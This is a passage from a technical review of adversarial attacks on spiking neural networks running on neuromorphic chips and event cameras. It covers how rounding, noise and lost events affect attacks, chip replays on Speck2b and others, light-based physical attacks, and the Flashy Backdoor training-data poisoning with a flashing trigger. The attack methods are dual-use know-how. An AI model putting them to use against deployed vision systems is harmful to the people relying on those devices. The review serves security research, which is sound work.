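### Rounding the weights

Suppose a neuron has no leak and a threshold of 1.00. A clean input activates 20 of its synapses once each and raises its potential to 0.96, so it doesn't fire. An attacker adds one event through another synapse, with a weight of 0.05. This raises the potential to 1.01, which is 0.01 above the threshold, so the neuron fires.

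Now suppose the chip stores each weight in 8 bits. If weights can lie between −1 and 1, the available values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart, and rounding to the nearest one changes a weight by at most half that. If all errors in this range are equally likely, their standard deviation is the step divided by √12, or about 0.0023. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total over 21 active synapses has a standard deviation of

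0.0023 × √21 ≈ 0.010

This is as large as the attacker's margin. On the chip, the neuron would fail to fire in roughly one case in six.

A second added event of the same weight, through yet another synapse, raises the potential to 1.06. The standard deviation of the rounding error barely grows, so the margin of 0.06 is now more than five standard deviations, and rounding would almost never undo the attack. Because rounding can undo the smallest attacks, an attacker can continue the search a little past the point where the class changes. The input-specific attack by Raptis and Stratigopoulos already includes a term that rewards a clear margin.

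The calculation assumes that the errors are independent across synapses, which isn't always true. If all 20 clean spikes came through one synapse, the same rounding error would repeat 20 times and the total error would have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Conversion software that always rounds down would be worse for the attacker. Each weight would lose about 0.004 on average, 22 of them would together lose 0.086, and even the two-event attack would fall short of the threshold. A third event would usually make up the difference.

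With coarser 4-bit weights, the steps are 17 times as wide and the total error in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.18. An error this large would outweigh the attack's effect, but it would also make the neuron misfire on clean inputs, so developers who use such coarse weights commonly train the network with the rounding applied.

Büchel and colleagues found that rounding weights to 8 bits barely changed clean accuracy. Their N-MNIST network scored 85.05% with full-precision weights and 85.2% with rounded ones. Rounding is also the easiest mismatch for an attacker to handle, because anyone who knows the rounding rule can apply it to the simulated weights before computing the attack.

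### Time steps and lost events

Büchel and colleagues ran their networks on the prototype chip Speck2b, and they consider time binning a more important source of mismatch than weight rounding. Their simulation processes all the spikes in a bin together. The chip has no time steps, so each neuron updates when a spike reaches it and fires as soon as its potential is high enough.

Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 has a potential of 0.6 and receives two spikes in the same time bin, through weights of 0.5 and −0.3. The simulation adds both, gets 0.8 and produces no spike. The chip handles the spikes one after the other. If the positive one comes first, the potential reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires before the chip processes the negative one. Speck2b has to process events in sequence, so events that arrive almost together may swap order, which can affect neurons in later layers.

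Converting an attack back from bins to events loses information too. In the chip experiments, each bin covered 2 milliseconds, so the simulated attack specified only the 2-millisecond window in which a pixel should report an event, while the chip needs an exact time. Büchel and colleagues compared the original and attacked bins and inserted the new events into the original recording. They ignored removals because SpikeFool makes so few. Finer bins reduce the mismatch but give the attack program more entries to search. For their universal patches, Büchel and colleagues used bins of half a millisecond, and patches made with coarser bins worked much less well on the chip.

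Each core can also process only a limited number of events in a given time. It buffers the rest, and some get lost. If a chip lost 1% of events at random, the one-event attack on the neuron above would fail about 19% of the time, because losing any one of the 21 events, each worth about 0.05, would bring the potential back below the threshold. The two-event attack would fail only if the chip lost at least two events, which would happen about 2% of the time.

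On a real chip, events are lost when too many arrive at once, rather than at random, and an attack can cause this by itself. The patches put most of their extra events near the start of the recording, and the chip had trouble processing the burst. One patch mostly failed for this reason, although most of the others worked. Büchel and colleagues suggest limiting the number of events in a patch so that the chip can process them all.

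### Errors in analog devices

A digital circuit only has to distinguish a high voltage from a low one, so a small disturbance doesn't change the result. *Improving the robustness of analog deep neural networks* notes that analog circuits lack this protection. Any disturbance goes directly into the weighted sum.

*Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* gives the conductance that represents a weight W as

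G = G_max × W / W_max + δG

where G_max is the highest conductance the chip can program, W_max is the largest weight in the group and δG is the error. The main contributors to δG are noise during programming and reading, differences between devices, and drift.

Suppose δG gives each active synapse in the worked example an error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The total error over 22 synapses then has a standard deviation of about 0.094, and the two-event attack has about a 74% chance of making the neuron fire. If the errors are fixed, the attack works every time on 74% of chips and never on the rest. If they are random, it works on 74% of runs on any chip, so an attacker who can repeat the input will soon succeed. The clean input would also make the neuron fire about a third of the time. In hardware-aware training, developers add simulated noise to make networks tolerate such errors.

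Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, studied both fixed and random errors on an IBM chip with phase-change memory, which stores a value as the resistance of a material that can be more or less crystalline. The chip writes each weight once and misses the target value by some amount, so this programming error is fixed. Read noise is random and comes from electrical fluctuations inside the device. Amplifiers and other circuits at the edge of the crossbar add output noise.

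The conductance of phase-change memory also drifts. In the worked example, a uniform loss of 1% would stop the one-event attack, while the two-event attack would still work with losses of more than 5%. In Lammie and colleagues' simulation of the chip, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 87.1% right after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. Attacks tended to become somewhat less successful over that week, with most of the change on the first day.

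Stuck cells cause much larger errors, but only in a few weights. Shang, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, worked out what happens when a chip represents each weight by the difference between two cells and one cell sticks at its lowest or highest conductance. For a weight of +0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, the results are:

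| Stuck cell | Stuck at lowest | Stuck at highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive cell | 0 | +1 |
| Negative cell | +0.05 (no change) | −0.95 |

In the worked example, one positive cell stuck at its highest conductance would by itself bring the neuron to its threshold. But a large network can contain several stuck cells without noticeably losing accuracy on clean inputs.

### Does the noise protect the network?

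An adversarial change is small and precise, so a chip's noise could plausibly spoil it. How well noise protects the chip depends on what the attacker knows about the noise, and Sorrentino and colleagues note that device-level studies often don't specify that knowledge.

In *Improving the accuracy and robustness of RRAM-based in-memory computing*, Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2022) measured the noise of a resistive RAM chip. They took 128,000 measurements, recording how often each correct sum produced each of the eight possible outputs of the chip's converter. They then simulated a ResNet-18, a conventional image network without spikes, and drew every partial sum's output at random from these frequencies. Training and running the network with this noise raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a black-box attack by up to about six percentage points. The attacker computed the altered images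 on a noise-free substitute network.

This experiment can't separate the effect of noisy training from that of a noisy chip. It also treats all errors as random. The measurements used random inputs on a real array, so some of the recorded spread probably came from fixed differences within the array, which an attacker who has the chip could learn.

Lammie and colleagues ran the attacked images on the chip itself. Their network, a small ResNet, again had no spikes. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 88.4% in the original software version to 84.3% on the chip. They used PGD and two attacks that need no gradient: Square, which tries random changes to square patches, and OnePixel, which changes very few pixels. Success rates counted only images the network had classified correctly. All three attacks succeeded most often against the original network, less often after hardware-aware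 training, less often still on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights, and least often on the analog chip.

That ranking somewhat favors the chip. Lammie and colleagues computed the attacks on the chip using a model of it, whereas they computed the other attacks directly on the versions being attacked. The model was good, with a clean accuracy of 84.9%, but it couldn't reproduce that particular chip's programming errors.

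They also used the model to compare types of noise. When each type reduced the network's accuracy by the same 5%, output noise gave more protection than weight noise. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise, unlike that of output noise, depends on the input. Fixed noise, drawn once, protected the network about as well as noise redrawn during use, which is surprising if attackers can learn fixed errors. One possible explanation is that the fixed errors also differed between computing an attack and testing it, as they would if the attacker had studied another copy of the chip.

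Training for imperfect hardware seems to make networks more robust to attack on its own. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, report a significant improvement even when the developer has limited knowledge of the hardware's defects. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit without a noisy chip.

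Any protection the chip's noise gives may not last, because chip designers want to reduce that noise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to reduce errors in analog chips, including error-correcting codes and spreading the bits of one weight over several devices. Lammie and colleagues expect analog chips to become easier to attack as such methods improve.

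### Defects that help an attacker

A defect can also make an attack stronger if the attacker knows about it. Shang and colleagues simulated a non-spiking network for handwritten digits on an RRAM crossbar. The network had been trained against adversarial attacks, and their attacker could read out every defect in the chip.

Their method, which builds on earlier work by Lv and colleagues, computes one gradient for the network without defects and another for the network with them. It then changes the pixels where the two gradients differ most, because the defects help the attacker most there. The images already had an ordinary PGD perturbation, and the attacker could change about ten more pixels.

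Under attack, accuracy fell to as low as 60.5% with stuck cells and to 49.4% with ordinary variation in conductance, although neither kind of defect noticeably affected accuracy on clean images. The defects did little to strengthen the ordinary PGD attack. Shang and colleagues reduced accuracy with stuck cells further, to 40.6%, by trying several combinations of larger and smaller pixel changes. *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (2023) reports success rates of nearly 100% for attacks that exploit the properties of RRAM.

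The attacker needs accurate information about the chip. The attack became weaker when the attacker knew the defects in only some layers, or assumed one cell per weight when the chip used two. An attacker who can read the conductance of every cell in a device may also have easier options, such as rewriting the weights. The result matters mainly because it shows that imperfect hardware isn't always safer.

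### Hidden gradients and attacks with the chip in the loop

The main objection to noise as a defense is that it may only hide the gradient, as a bad surrogate can in a simulated SNN. Cherupally and colleagues used a black-box attack for this reason, noting that rounding and noisy conversion both interfere with the gradient, which can give "a false sense of adversarial robustness". They cite earlier research in which attackers replaced the gradient of the rounding step with an approximation and reduced the accuracy of coarsely rounded networks to about zero.

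In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) tested the objection in simulation. They ran a conventional ResNet-20 on models of RRAM crossbars whose wires and circuits distort the output currents. The worst crossbar reduced the network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 92.4% to 88.3%. They then attacked the network with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 or 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

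| Network runs on | Attacker computes the attack on | Accuracy at 1/255 | Accuracy at 2/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital hardware | Digital hardware | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Crossbar | Digital hardware | 55.0% | 17.2% |
| Crossbar | Matching crossbar | 28.8% | 1.9% |

The crossbar seems to add 35 points of accuracy at the smaller attack strength, but 26 of them disappear when the attacker computes with the matching crossbar. At the larger strength, nearly all the protection disappears. The remaining nine points at the smaller strength may overstate the crossbar's protection, because the attacker used it only for the forward calculation and assumed perfect arithmetic when computing the gradient.

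Roy and colleagues also used the Square attack, which needs no gradient. Images tuned by querying a digital copy left 9% accuracy on digital hardware and 74% on a second crossbar, which had smaller errors than the one in the table. When the attacker queried this second crossbar instead, with only 30 queries and a larger permitted change, the crossbar's accuracy was 66.6%, about the same as the 67.5% on digital hardware under the same limits. This suggests that the 74% mostly reflects poor transfer from one kind of hardware to another, although Roy and colleagues concluded from it that analog hardware must change the classification itself.

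An attack computed on the wrong model of the crossbar can work less well than one that ignores the hardware. Against the crossbar with the smallest errors, an attack that ignored the hardware left 17.6% accuracy, while one computed on the crossbar with the largest errors left 43.5%. Someone who steals one chip can therefore expect difficulty attacking a different design. Lammie and colleagues argue that, with analog hardware, even two copies of the same chip differ too much for one set of altered images to work on many devices. However, they report no test on a second copy, and the rounding example suggests that slightly larger changes may well transfer.

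Lammie and colleagues also put the real chip in the loop. Nobody can read its exact weights, so they estimated them from its behavior:

1. They sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar, recorded the outputs and solved for the weights that fitted them best. A column has 256 weights, so this gave about eight noisy measurements per weight.
2. They ran each image through the chip and recorded the input to every layer.
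3. They computed the gradient in software from the recorded inputs and the estimated weights.
4. They changed the image and ran it through the chip again.

Each step depends on the last, so the process is slow and the conductances can drift while it runs. They therefore attacked only 1,000 images, and they note that an attacker can re-estimate the weights during the process.

These attacks were more effective on the chip than those computed on its model, so part of the original protection came from the attacker's incomplete knowledge. They were still less effective than attacks on the simulated digital accelerator. OnePixel, which uses the chip's outputs and no gradient, was also less effective on the chip than on the simulated accelerator. The OnePixel result is the best evidence that analog noise does more than hide the gradient, but random noise can also disrupt a search based on outputs.

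An attacker can reduce random noise by averaging the gradient over repeated runs. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose the true value for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. A single run then gives the right sign only about 63% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.03 and gives the right sign more than 99.9% of the time. With this method, called expectation over transformation, a 30-step attack would need 3,000 runs per image instead of 30.

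Neither Lammie and colleagues nor Cherupally and colleagues report averaging gradients over repeated runs, so they measured protection against an attacker who doesn't try very hard to remove the noise. Averaging wouldn't remove all of the protection, because the device adds fresh noise when it classifies the finished image, but the attacker can allow for that with a larger margin.

### Noise in spiking networks

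The crossbar experiments by Roy, Cherupally, Shang, Lammie and their colleagues all used conventional networks, and their results may not carry over to SNNs. A conventional network typically uses each crossbar once per calculation, while an SNN uses it at every time step. Ignoring leaks and resets, a fixed error repeated over 16 steps adds up to 16 times its original size, and so does the effect of an adversarial change that lasts throughout. Independent random errors partly cancel, so they grow only about fourfold. By this rough argument, read noise should protect an SNN less than it protects a conventional network, while fixed errors should matter just as much in both.

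There is little research on how rounding affects attacks on SNNs. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a form of random rounding as a defense. The developer can adjust the size of the rounding steps to trade accuracy on clean inputs against robustness. Unlike this defense, ordinary weight rounding on a digital chip is fixed, so an attacker can copy it. As with analog noise, a fair test of random rounding would average the attacker's gradients over many random draws.

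## Adversarial inputs tested on fabricated chips

Few researchers have run adversarial inputs on a fabricated spiking chip. In the most detailed experiment, Büchel and colleagues replayed SpikeFool attacks on Speck2b, a prototype of SynSense's Speck. About 85% of the attacks that had worked in simulation also fooled the chip. Other researchers have used SpiNNaker, Akida and Loihi, but much less is known about how well simulated attacks carry over to those chips.

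### Replaying SpikeFool on Speck2b

A computer sent recorded events from the IBM Gestures dataset to an FPGA, which passed each event to the Speck2b chip at the right time. The experiment didn't use the chip's built-in event camera. The network had five layers and resembled the gesture classifier from the simulated experiments, but it lacked batch normalization, a step that rescales signals between layers, because the chip doesn't support the constant offsets this step adds. Büchel and colleagues also rescaled the weights and rounded them to 8 bits.

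The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the network but computed every attack in simulation. For the chip experiment, they used time bins of 2 milliseconds instead of 10, so a 200-millisecond recording had 100 bins and about 3.3 million entries, five times as many as with the longer bins. Simulating the same recording at the chip's microsecond resolution would take 200,000 time steps, which they considered too much computation. They also let one bin hold several events, up to the largest number in any bin of the original recording.

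To turn the attacked bins back into events for the chip, they inserted only the added events into the original recording. If a pixel had one event in a bin before the attack and two after it, the program kept the recorded event at its exact time and inserted one more.

The program ignored deletions, which SpikeFool rarely makes. If gesture attacks had the same ratio as N-MNIST attacks, 28 additions per deletion, an attack with 900 added events would lose about 32 deletions in the conversion. This is a small share of the changes, but SpikeFool is designed to make as few changes as possible, so some of the deletions probably mattered.

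### How many attacks carried over

In the December 2022 journal version of their paper, Büchel and colleagues report success rates of 88.05% on the chip and 93.28% in simulation, and describe the test set as 777 gesture recordings. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Networks for Event-Based Vision* (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detailed counts.

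| Recordings | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 |
| Classified correctly in simulation, then attacked | 833 |
| Attack succeeded in simulation, then replayed on the chip | 777 |
| Of the 777, original version classified correctly by the chip | 753 |
| Of the 777, attacked version misclassified by the chip | 663 |

The journal's percentages match these counts, since 777 divided by 833 is 93.28% and 663 divided by 753 is 88.05%. The simulation rate therefore includes every recording that SpikeFool attacked, while the chip rate leaves out the 56 on which the attack had already failed in simulation. The gap of five percentage points therefore understates how much less effective the attack was on the chip.

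Of the 777 attacks that worked in simulation, 663 also worked on the chip. This 85.3% is a better measure of transfer, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way. It can't be compared fairly with the 93.28% success rate in simulation, which covers all 833 recordings, because the other 56 attacks were not tested on the chip. The chip's rate over all 833 would be 79.6% if none of those 56 had fooled it and 86.3% if all of them had.

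Some of the 663 successes could be mistakes that the chip would have made without an attack. The journal version doesn't give the chip's error rate on unaltered recordings, but according to the 2021 version, Speck2b misclassified 24 of the 777 originals, or 3.1%. Even if all 24 are among the 663 successes, the remaining 639 are 84.9% of the 753 recordings that the chip classified correctly without an attack, so ordinary errors explain very little of the result. The 3.1% isn't the chip's overall error rate, because the 777 included only recordings that the simulated network had classified correctly. The simulated network misclassified 16.7% of the original random sample of 1,000.

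Büchel and colleagues do not report a further control, which would be to test the chip with as many randomly placed events as SpikeFool adds. They believe the network resists scattered noise, and they observed that SpikeFool often inserts small clusters of events in important places.

### The size of the attacks and the reasons some failed

Successful attacks on the chip added a median of 903 events, or 9.3% of the number in the original recording. A minority of recordings needed far more. In the simulated gesture experiments with coarser bins, SpikeFool's median was 200 changes at a comparable setting. Büchel and colleagues say that finer bins make an attack harder to find, and the changed network may also have contributed to the higher median. The chip didn't, because they computed the attacks before running them on it.

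Most of the attacked gestures were classified as "other", one of the dataset's classes. A gesture-controlled device would probably ignore such a command, which is less dangerous than carrying out a false one. There were exceptions, such as left-hand waves, which were most often classified as clockwise left-hand movements.

Büchel and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why 114 of the attacks failed on the chip: rounded weights, events dropped for lack of capacity, and information lost in the conversion from bins to events. They didn't measure how much each contributed, but two fairly easy tests would help: rerunning the attacks in simulation with the chip's rounded weights, and replaying the recordings on the chip at a quarter of the speed. The network's neurons don't leak, so an ideal chip would give the same answer at any speed. If an attack started working again at the slower speed,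 it had probably failed before because the chip dropped events.

SpikeFool's attacks have little margin for error, but an attacker with a Speck development kit could replay each one on the chip and keep adding events until the chip misclassified the input. Büchel and colleagues didn't try this. Their 85.3% comes from a single attempt computed in simulation, and an attacker who could test on the chip would probably do better.

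### Patches on the chip

Büchel and colleagues also tested their universal patches on Speck2b. Each patch was meant to make the network report one chosen gesture. They counted a success only if the recording belonged to a different class and the network reported the chosen one. For comparison, they tested random patches of the same size.

| Target class | Computed patch, simulation | Computed patch, chip | Random patch, simulation | Random patch, chip |
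| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% | 43% |
| Right-hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Left-hand wave | 89.8% | 94.1% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| Right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 81.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right hand counterclockwise | 79.7% | 65.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Left hand counterclockwise | 51.5% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
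| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Air drum | 79.1% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Other | 64.7% | 66.8% | 16.6% | 17.7% |

The average over the eleven classes fell from 77.0% in simulation to 67.7% on the chip. Arm roll accounts for more than half of that drop. Without that class, the averages are 78.3% in simulation and 74.0% on the chip.

Büchel and colleagues blame the arm-roll failure on the opening burst of events, which overloaded the chip. The events it did process were hard to tell from a hand clap, which happens in the same central part of the image. The random patches fit this explanation, producing "hand clap" 18.8% of the time in simulation but 43% on the chip, so the chip seems more likely to output that class when it receives a large burst of events.

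The same tendency may explain why the hand-clap patch's success rate rose from 90.3% in simulation to 94.0% on the chip. Its advantage over a random patch, however, shrank from about 72 percentage points to 51. Three other patches improved by two to four points, which may be chance.

The patches for the two waving gestures also look more effective than they are. The left-hand wave patch worked 94.1% of the time on the chip, but random events produced the same answer 72.2% of the time. The best evidence that the computed patches work comes from gestures such as air drum and clockwise right-hand movement. For both, the computed patch succeeded more than 80% of the time on the chip, while random patches never succeeded.

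The random patches have a weakness as a control because they match the computed patches in size but not necessarily in number of events. Each pixel in a random patch had a 50% chance of producing an event at each time step. If the steps lasted half a millisecond, as they did for the computed patches, each pixel produced about 200 events in 200 milliseconds. A random patch of only 10 by 10 pixels would then contain about 20,000 events, so the random patches may also have overloaded the chip.

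The network's answer also evidently depends heavily on where movement occurs. When Büchel and colleagues moved a patch far from where the gesture normally happens, the network usually gave a different wrong answer, often the gesture associated with the new location. The researchers suggest using a larger network that recognizes a gesture anywhere in view, if the hardware allows it. The patches might work less well on such a network, because an attacker could no longer produce a chosen answer mainly by adding activity in the right place.

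### Few-pixel attacks on SpiNNaker

Paudel, Itani and Tragoudas (2021), in *Resiliency of SNN on Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a different kind of attack, the few-pixel attack, in software simulators and on SpiNNaker. It changes only a handful of pixels but can change each of them a lot. A black-box attacker can find such changes by trial and error, keeping the ones that help.

Earlier studies had described SNNs as resistant after testing them against a small number of attacks. Paudel and colleagues tested more, concluded that SNNs aren't inherently robust to many few-pixel attacks, and proposed a defense. Their abstract gives no success rates for the simulators or SpiNNaker.

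The abstract doesn't specify whether the program queried a simulator or SpiNNaker itself, which we'd need to know to interpret the test. If the program searched for an attack on a simulator and the researchers then replayed it on SpiNNaker, they measured transfer. If the program queried SpiNNaker, it could adapt to the chip's errors during the search. That would be a realistic attack on a device whose outputs the attacker can see, but its success wouldn't show whether simulated attacks carry over.

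SpiNNaker is also an easier test of transfer than Speck2b, because it computes its neurons in software, usually in fixed time steps, much as a simulator does. Close agreement between a simulator and SpiNNaker would therefore be weak evidence about chips whose neurons respond to each event as it arrives.

### Akida and Loihi

In *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, Kaczmarek (2026) measured how much energy a defense called Hierarchical Temporal Defense uses on BrainChip's AKD1000, an earlier chip than the AKD1500 now in production. The defense reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 82.1% to 18.7%, and that of temporal jitter attacks, which shift events in time, from 75.8% to 25.1%. The system used about 45 microjoules per inference, and the fully defended version drew less dynamic power than expected because the defense made the network's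 activity sparser.

The undefended rates suggest that attackers can often fool an unprotected network on Akida. But the reported rates compare a system with and without a defense, not a chip with its simulation, so we can't use them to calculate how many attacks that worked in simulation failed on the chip.

The fall to 18.7% is also ambiguous, because the defense may have made the network more robust or may only have made the gradient less useful to the attacker, as a bad surrogate does in simulation. The jitter result is some evidence for real robustness if the jitter was random, since random shifts don't depend on a gradient. A stronger test would let an attacker who knows about the defense compute attacks designed to get past it.

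In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek reports another experiment with an Akida chip in the control loop. The system completed 92% of its missions despite combined adversarial and environmental faults. It also included a safety supervisor and an interface for a human operator, either of which could have saved a mission after the network made a mistake. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the attacks caused errors on the chip.

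The relevant paper for Loihi is *Adversarial vulnerability of neuromorphic processors demonstrated on Loihi chip*, by Raptis and Stratigopoulos. Their 2026 paper *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* cites it among studies of adversarial input generation and lists its venue as AICAS, an IEEE conference on circuits for artificial intelligence, in September 2026. By early December only this citation of the paper had turned up, and it doesn't give the task, the type of attack, the generation of Loihi or a success rate.

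The reference doesn't confirm that Raptis and Stratigopoulos ran the attacks from their 2025 paper, which they had computed in software, though that is a natural guess. The Loihi energy figures in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* are estimates from operation counts, and they leave measurements on the chip to future work.

### What the chip tests have in common

A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the abstract or, for Loihi, from the reference. The table leaves out Kaczmarek's mission experiment because its outcome wasn't how often the attack caused a misclassification.

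| Study | Chip | Task | Attacker's knowledge | Attack computed on | Success in simulation | Success on chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Büchel and colleagues, SpikeFool | Speck2b | 11 gesture classes, any wrong answer | White-box | Simulation | 93.3% of 833 | 85.3% of the 777 that worked in simulation |
| Büchel and colleagues, patches | Speck2b | 11 gesture classes, one chosen answer | White-box | Simulation | 77.0% on average | 67.7% on average |
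| Paudel and colleagues | SpiNNaker | — | Black-box | — | — | — |
| Kaczmarek, no defense | Akida AKD1000 | Edge robotics | — | — | — | 82.1% gradient-based, 75.8% jitter |
| Kaczmarek, with defense | Akida AKD1000 | Edge robotics | — | — | — | 18.7% gradient-based, 25.1% jitter |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos, cited paper | Loihi | — | — | — | — | — |

Only the Speck2b experiments allow a comparison between simulation and chip. They show that 8-bit rounding, slightly reordered events and some lost events don't reliably stop an attack. We can't use them to estimate what share of attacks would transfer to Akida or Loihi, whose circuits and number formats differ, and they provide little evidence about analog spiking chips.

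The gesture task is small, with eleven classes and clips of a fifth of a second. In a network with more layers, timing errors could build up further, which might make more attacks fail. The errors would probably also cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which a developer would have to correct before selling the product.

We also don't know how much the result varies from one chip to another. Büchel and colleagues report results for a single prototype, and in the 2021 version they warn that anyone repeating the experiment should expect slightly different results because of manufacturing variation. Replaying the same 777 attacks on ten chips would be a simple way to find out. The answer would matter to an attacker who wants one set of inputs to work on every copy of a product.

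Three of the five researchers worked for SynSense, which makes the chip. They disclosed this and made their code available. An independent repetition would still be valuable, especially one in which the attacker has a different network from the one on the chip, a case Büchel and colleagues name as an open question. Transfer rates between simulated networks in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests ranged from 8% to 99%, so the 85.3% for an attacker with the chip's own network may be a poor guide to what attackers without it could achieve.

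All the Speck2b attacks reached the chip as digital events sent through the FPGA, not through a lens. The attacker could add an event at any pixel and choose its time to within 2 milliseconds, or half a millisecond for the patches. If a finished product used the chip's own camera, an attacker would normally have to create those events with light. Büchel and colleagues suggest placing a light-emitting device in the camera's view, but they didn't build one. They name patches that work from different distances and angles as a natural next step.

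## Attacks through the event camera

An attacker who can only put light or objects in front of a camera has much less control over events than the Speck2b attacks assumed. The amount of control depends on how the camera's pixels respond to light.

### How a pixel produces events

A pixel in an event camera measures the light it receives, takes the logarithm and compares it with a value stored at its last event. If I is the light intensity and C the contrast threshold, the pixel emits an event when

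|ln I(now) − ln I(stored)| ≥ C

*Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data* (Lee and Myung, 2022) uses an equivalent rule. Each event has a polarity, ON for brightening or OFF for dimming. After an event, the pixel stores the new value and pauses briefly before it can emit another.

Because of the logarithm, only the ratio between the old and new intensity matters. With a threshold of 0.2, the light has to rise by about 22% or fall by about 18% to trigger an event. If the light gradually doubles, the logarithm rises by 0.69 and the pixel emits three ON events. A sudden doubling may produce fewer, because the light can finish changing while the pixel is paused. Steady light produces no events apart from noise, however bright it is.

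### What an attacker can do with light

An attacker can easily add events with a lamp. If a pixel already receives 10 units of light and the lamp adds 10 more, the light doubles, which is well above the threshold for an event. If the pixel already receives 100 units, the same lamp adds only 10% and causes no event, so an attack that works in a dim room may fail in sunlight.

The attacker has little control over polarity. A lamp causes ON events when it lights up and OFF events when it goes out. To cause only ON events, the attacker would have to brighten the lamp by 22% for each one, so ten in a row would require 7.4 times the original brightness, and fifty about 22,000 times.

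Removing a chosen event is much harder. When the edge of a moving hand passes a pixel, the attacker would have to add or remove exactly enough light, at that pixel and moment, to keep the change below the threshold. Glare can suppress events, but the attacker can't choose which ones. Suppose an edge changes the light at a pixel from 10 units to 15, which normally causes two events. If a steady lamp shining into the lens adds 100 units, the light changes from 110 to 115, and the pixel emits nothing. A lamp that lights the scene evenly wouldn't suppress the events, because it brightens both sides of the edge by the same factor.

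Timing is also imprecise. *Demystifying Event-Based Camera Latency* (2025) reports measurements on a commercial camera showing that changing its settings can increase the average delay and its variation tenfold. The worst delays can exceed 1 to 2 milliseconds even when only 0.005% of the pixels (50 in a million) are active at once. An event created with light could therefore easily fall outside the 2-millisecond bin that SpikeFool chose for it.

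An attacker also can't easily hit a single pixel. In a field trial reported in *Laser warning and pointed optics detection using an event camera* (Boehrer, Kuijf and Dijk, 2024), a laser 2 kilometers away produced a spot about 10 pixels wide.

Lee and Myung's own attack shows how much more an attacker can do with access to the data. They shift the times of recorded events and add new ones at the pixels where, judging by the gradient, they will do the most damage. The attack succeeded 97.95% of the time against a conventional, non-spiking network on N-Caltech101, a set of pictures recorded with a moving event camera. An attacker in the scene can't retime events this way, so a physical attack has to work even when its events arrive only roughly where and when they should.

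### Flashy Backdoor

Flashy Backdoor, presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2025, gets around this imprecision by using a very crude signal, a light flashing into the lens. The network responds to the light because the attacker has tampered with its training data, so the attack doesn't work on a device whose training data the attacker couldn't reach.

The attacker adds altered recordings to the training data, each containing a trigger and carrying a label of the attacker's choice. The network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. The attacker could do this through a public dataset or a company that trains networks for others. The attack needs only a small share of altered recordings, 10% in the main experiments, and doesn't require knowledge of the network's design or weights.

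One earlier backdoor for event data used a fixed patch in every frame. A real camera wouldn't keep recording such a patch, because its pixels adapt to the new brightness and stop producing events. The researchers therefore simulated a strobe. Their software divides each recording into 16 frames, and they filled a few of them entirely with events, leaving at least one normal frame between flashes.

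In edited recordings from the gesture dataset DVS128-Gesture, two such flashes near the start succeeded on 100% of the recordings that didn't already belong to the target class. Accuracy on normal recordings was 91.7%. A single flash at the start succeeded only 19% of the time. Flashes at the end worked less well, and the researchers suggest this is because neurons then have less time to build up potential.

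For the physical test, the researchers recorded four people making the same gestures in front of a Metavision EVK3-HD event camera. They flashed a household flashlight or a red laser pointer at the camera in 78 recordings and used no trigger in another 89. They held the flashlight 20 centimeters from the sensor at a 45-degree angle. From farther away, its beam spread too much to reproduce the trigger. The laser pointer worked from various positions and distances, but the researchers give no maximum range.

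They tested these recordings on networks trained only with simulated flashes. The table shows averages, with one normal frame between flashes.

| Simulated trigger in training | Accuracy on normal recordings | Flashed recordings given the target label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean network) | 76.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 flash, ON and OFF events | 67.8% | 32.0% |
| 3 flashes, ON and OFF events | 71.5% | 97.9% |
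| 5 flashes, ON and OFF events | 70.0% | 90.2% |
| 3 flashes, one polarity | 72.7% | 45.7% |
| 3 flashes, the other polarity | 60.3% | 60.7% |

The 100% success rate comes from edited recordings, while the best physical result is 97.9%, or about 76 of 78 recordings. On normal recordings, that network was about five percentage points less accurate than the clean one. In the worst case, with five flashes of one polarity, accuracy fell by 26 points. Triggers with both polarities worked best because real flashes contain both.

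The physical attack probably worked so well because it didn't need precise timing. The recordings lasted about six seconds, so each of the 16 frames covered nearly 0.4 seconds if they were equal in length. Someone can flash a lamp by hand at that speed, and a delay of a few milliseconds makes no difference.

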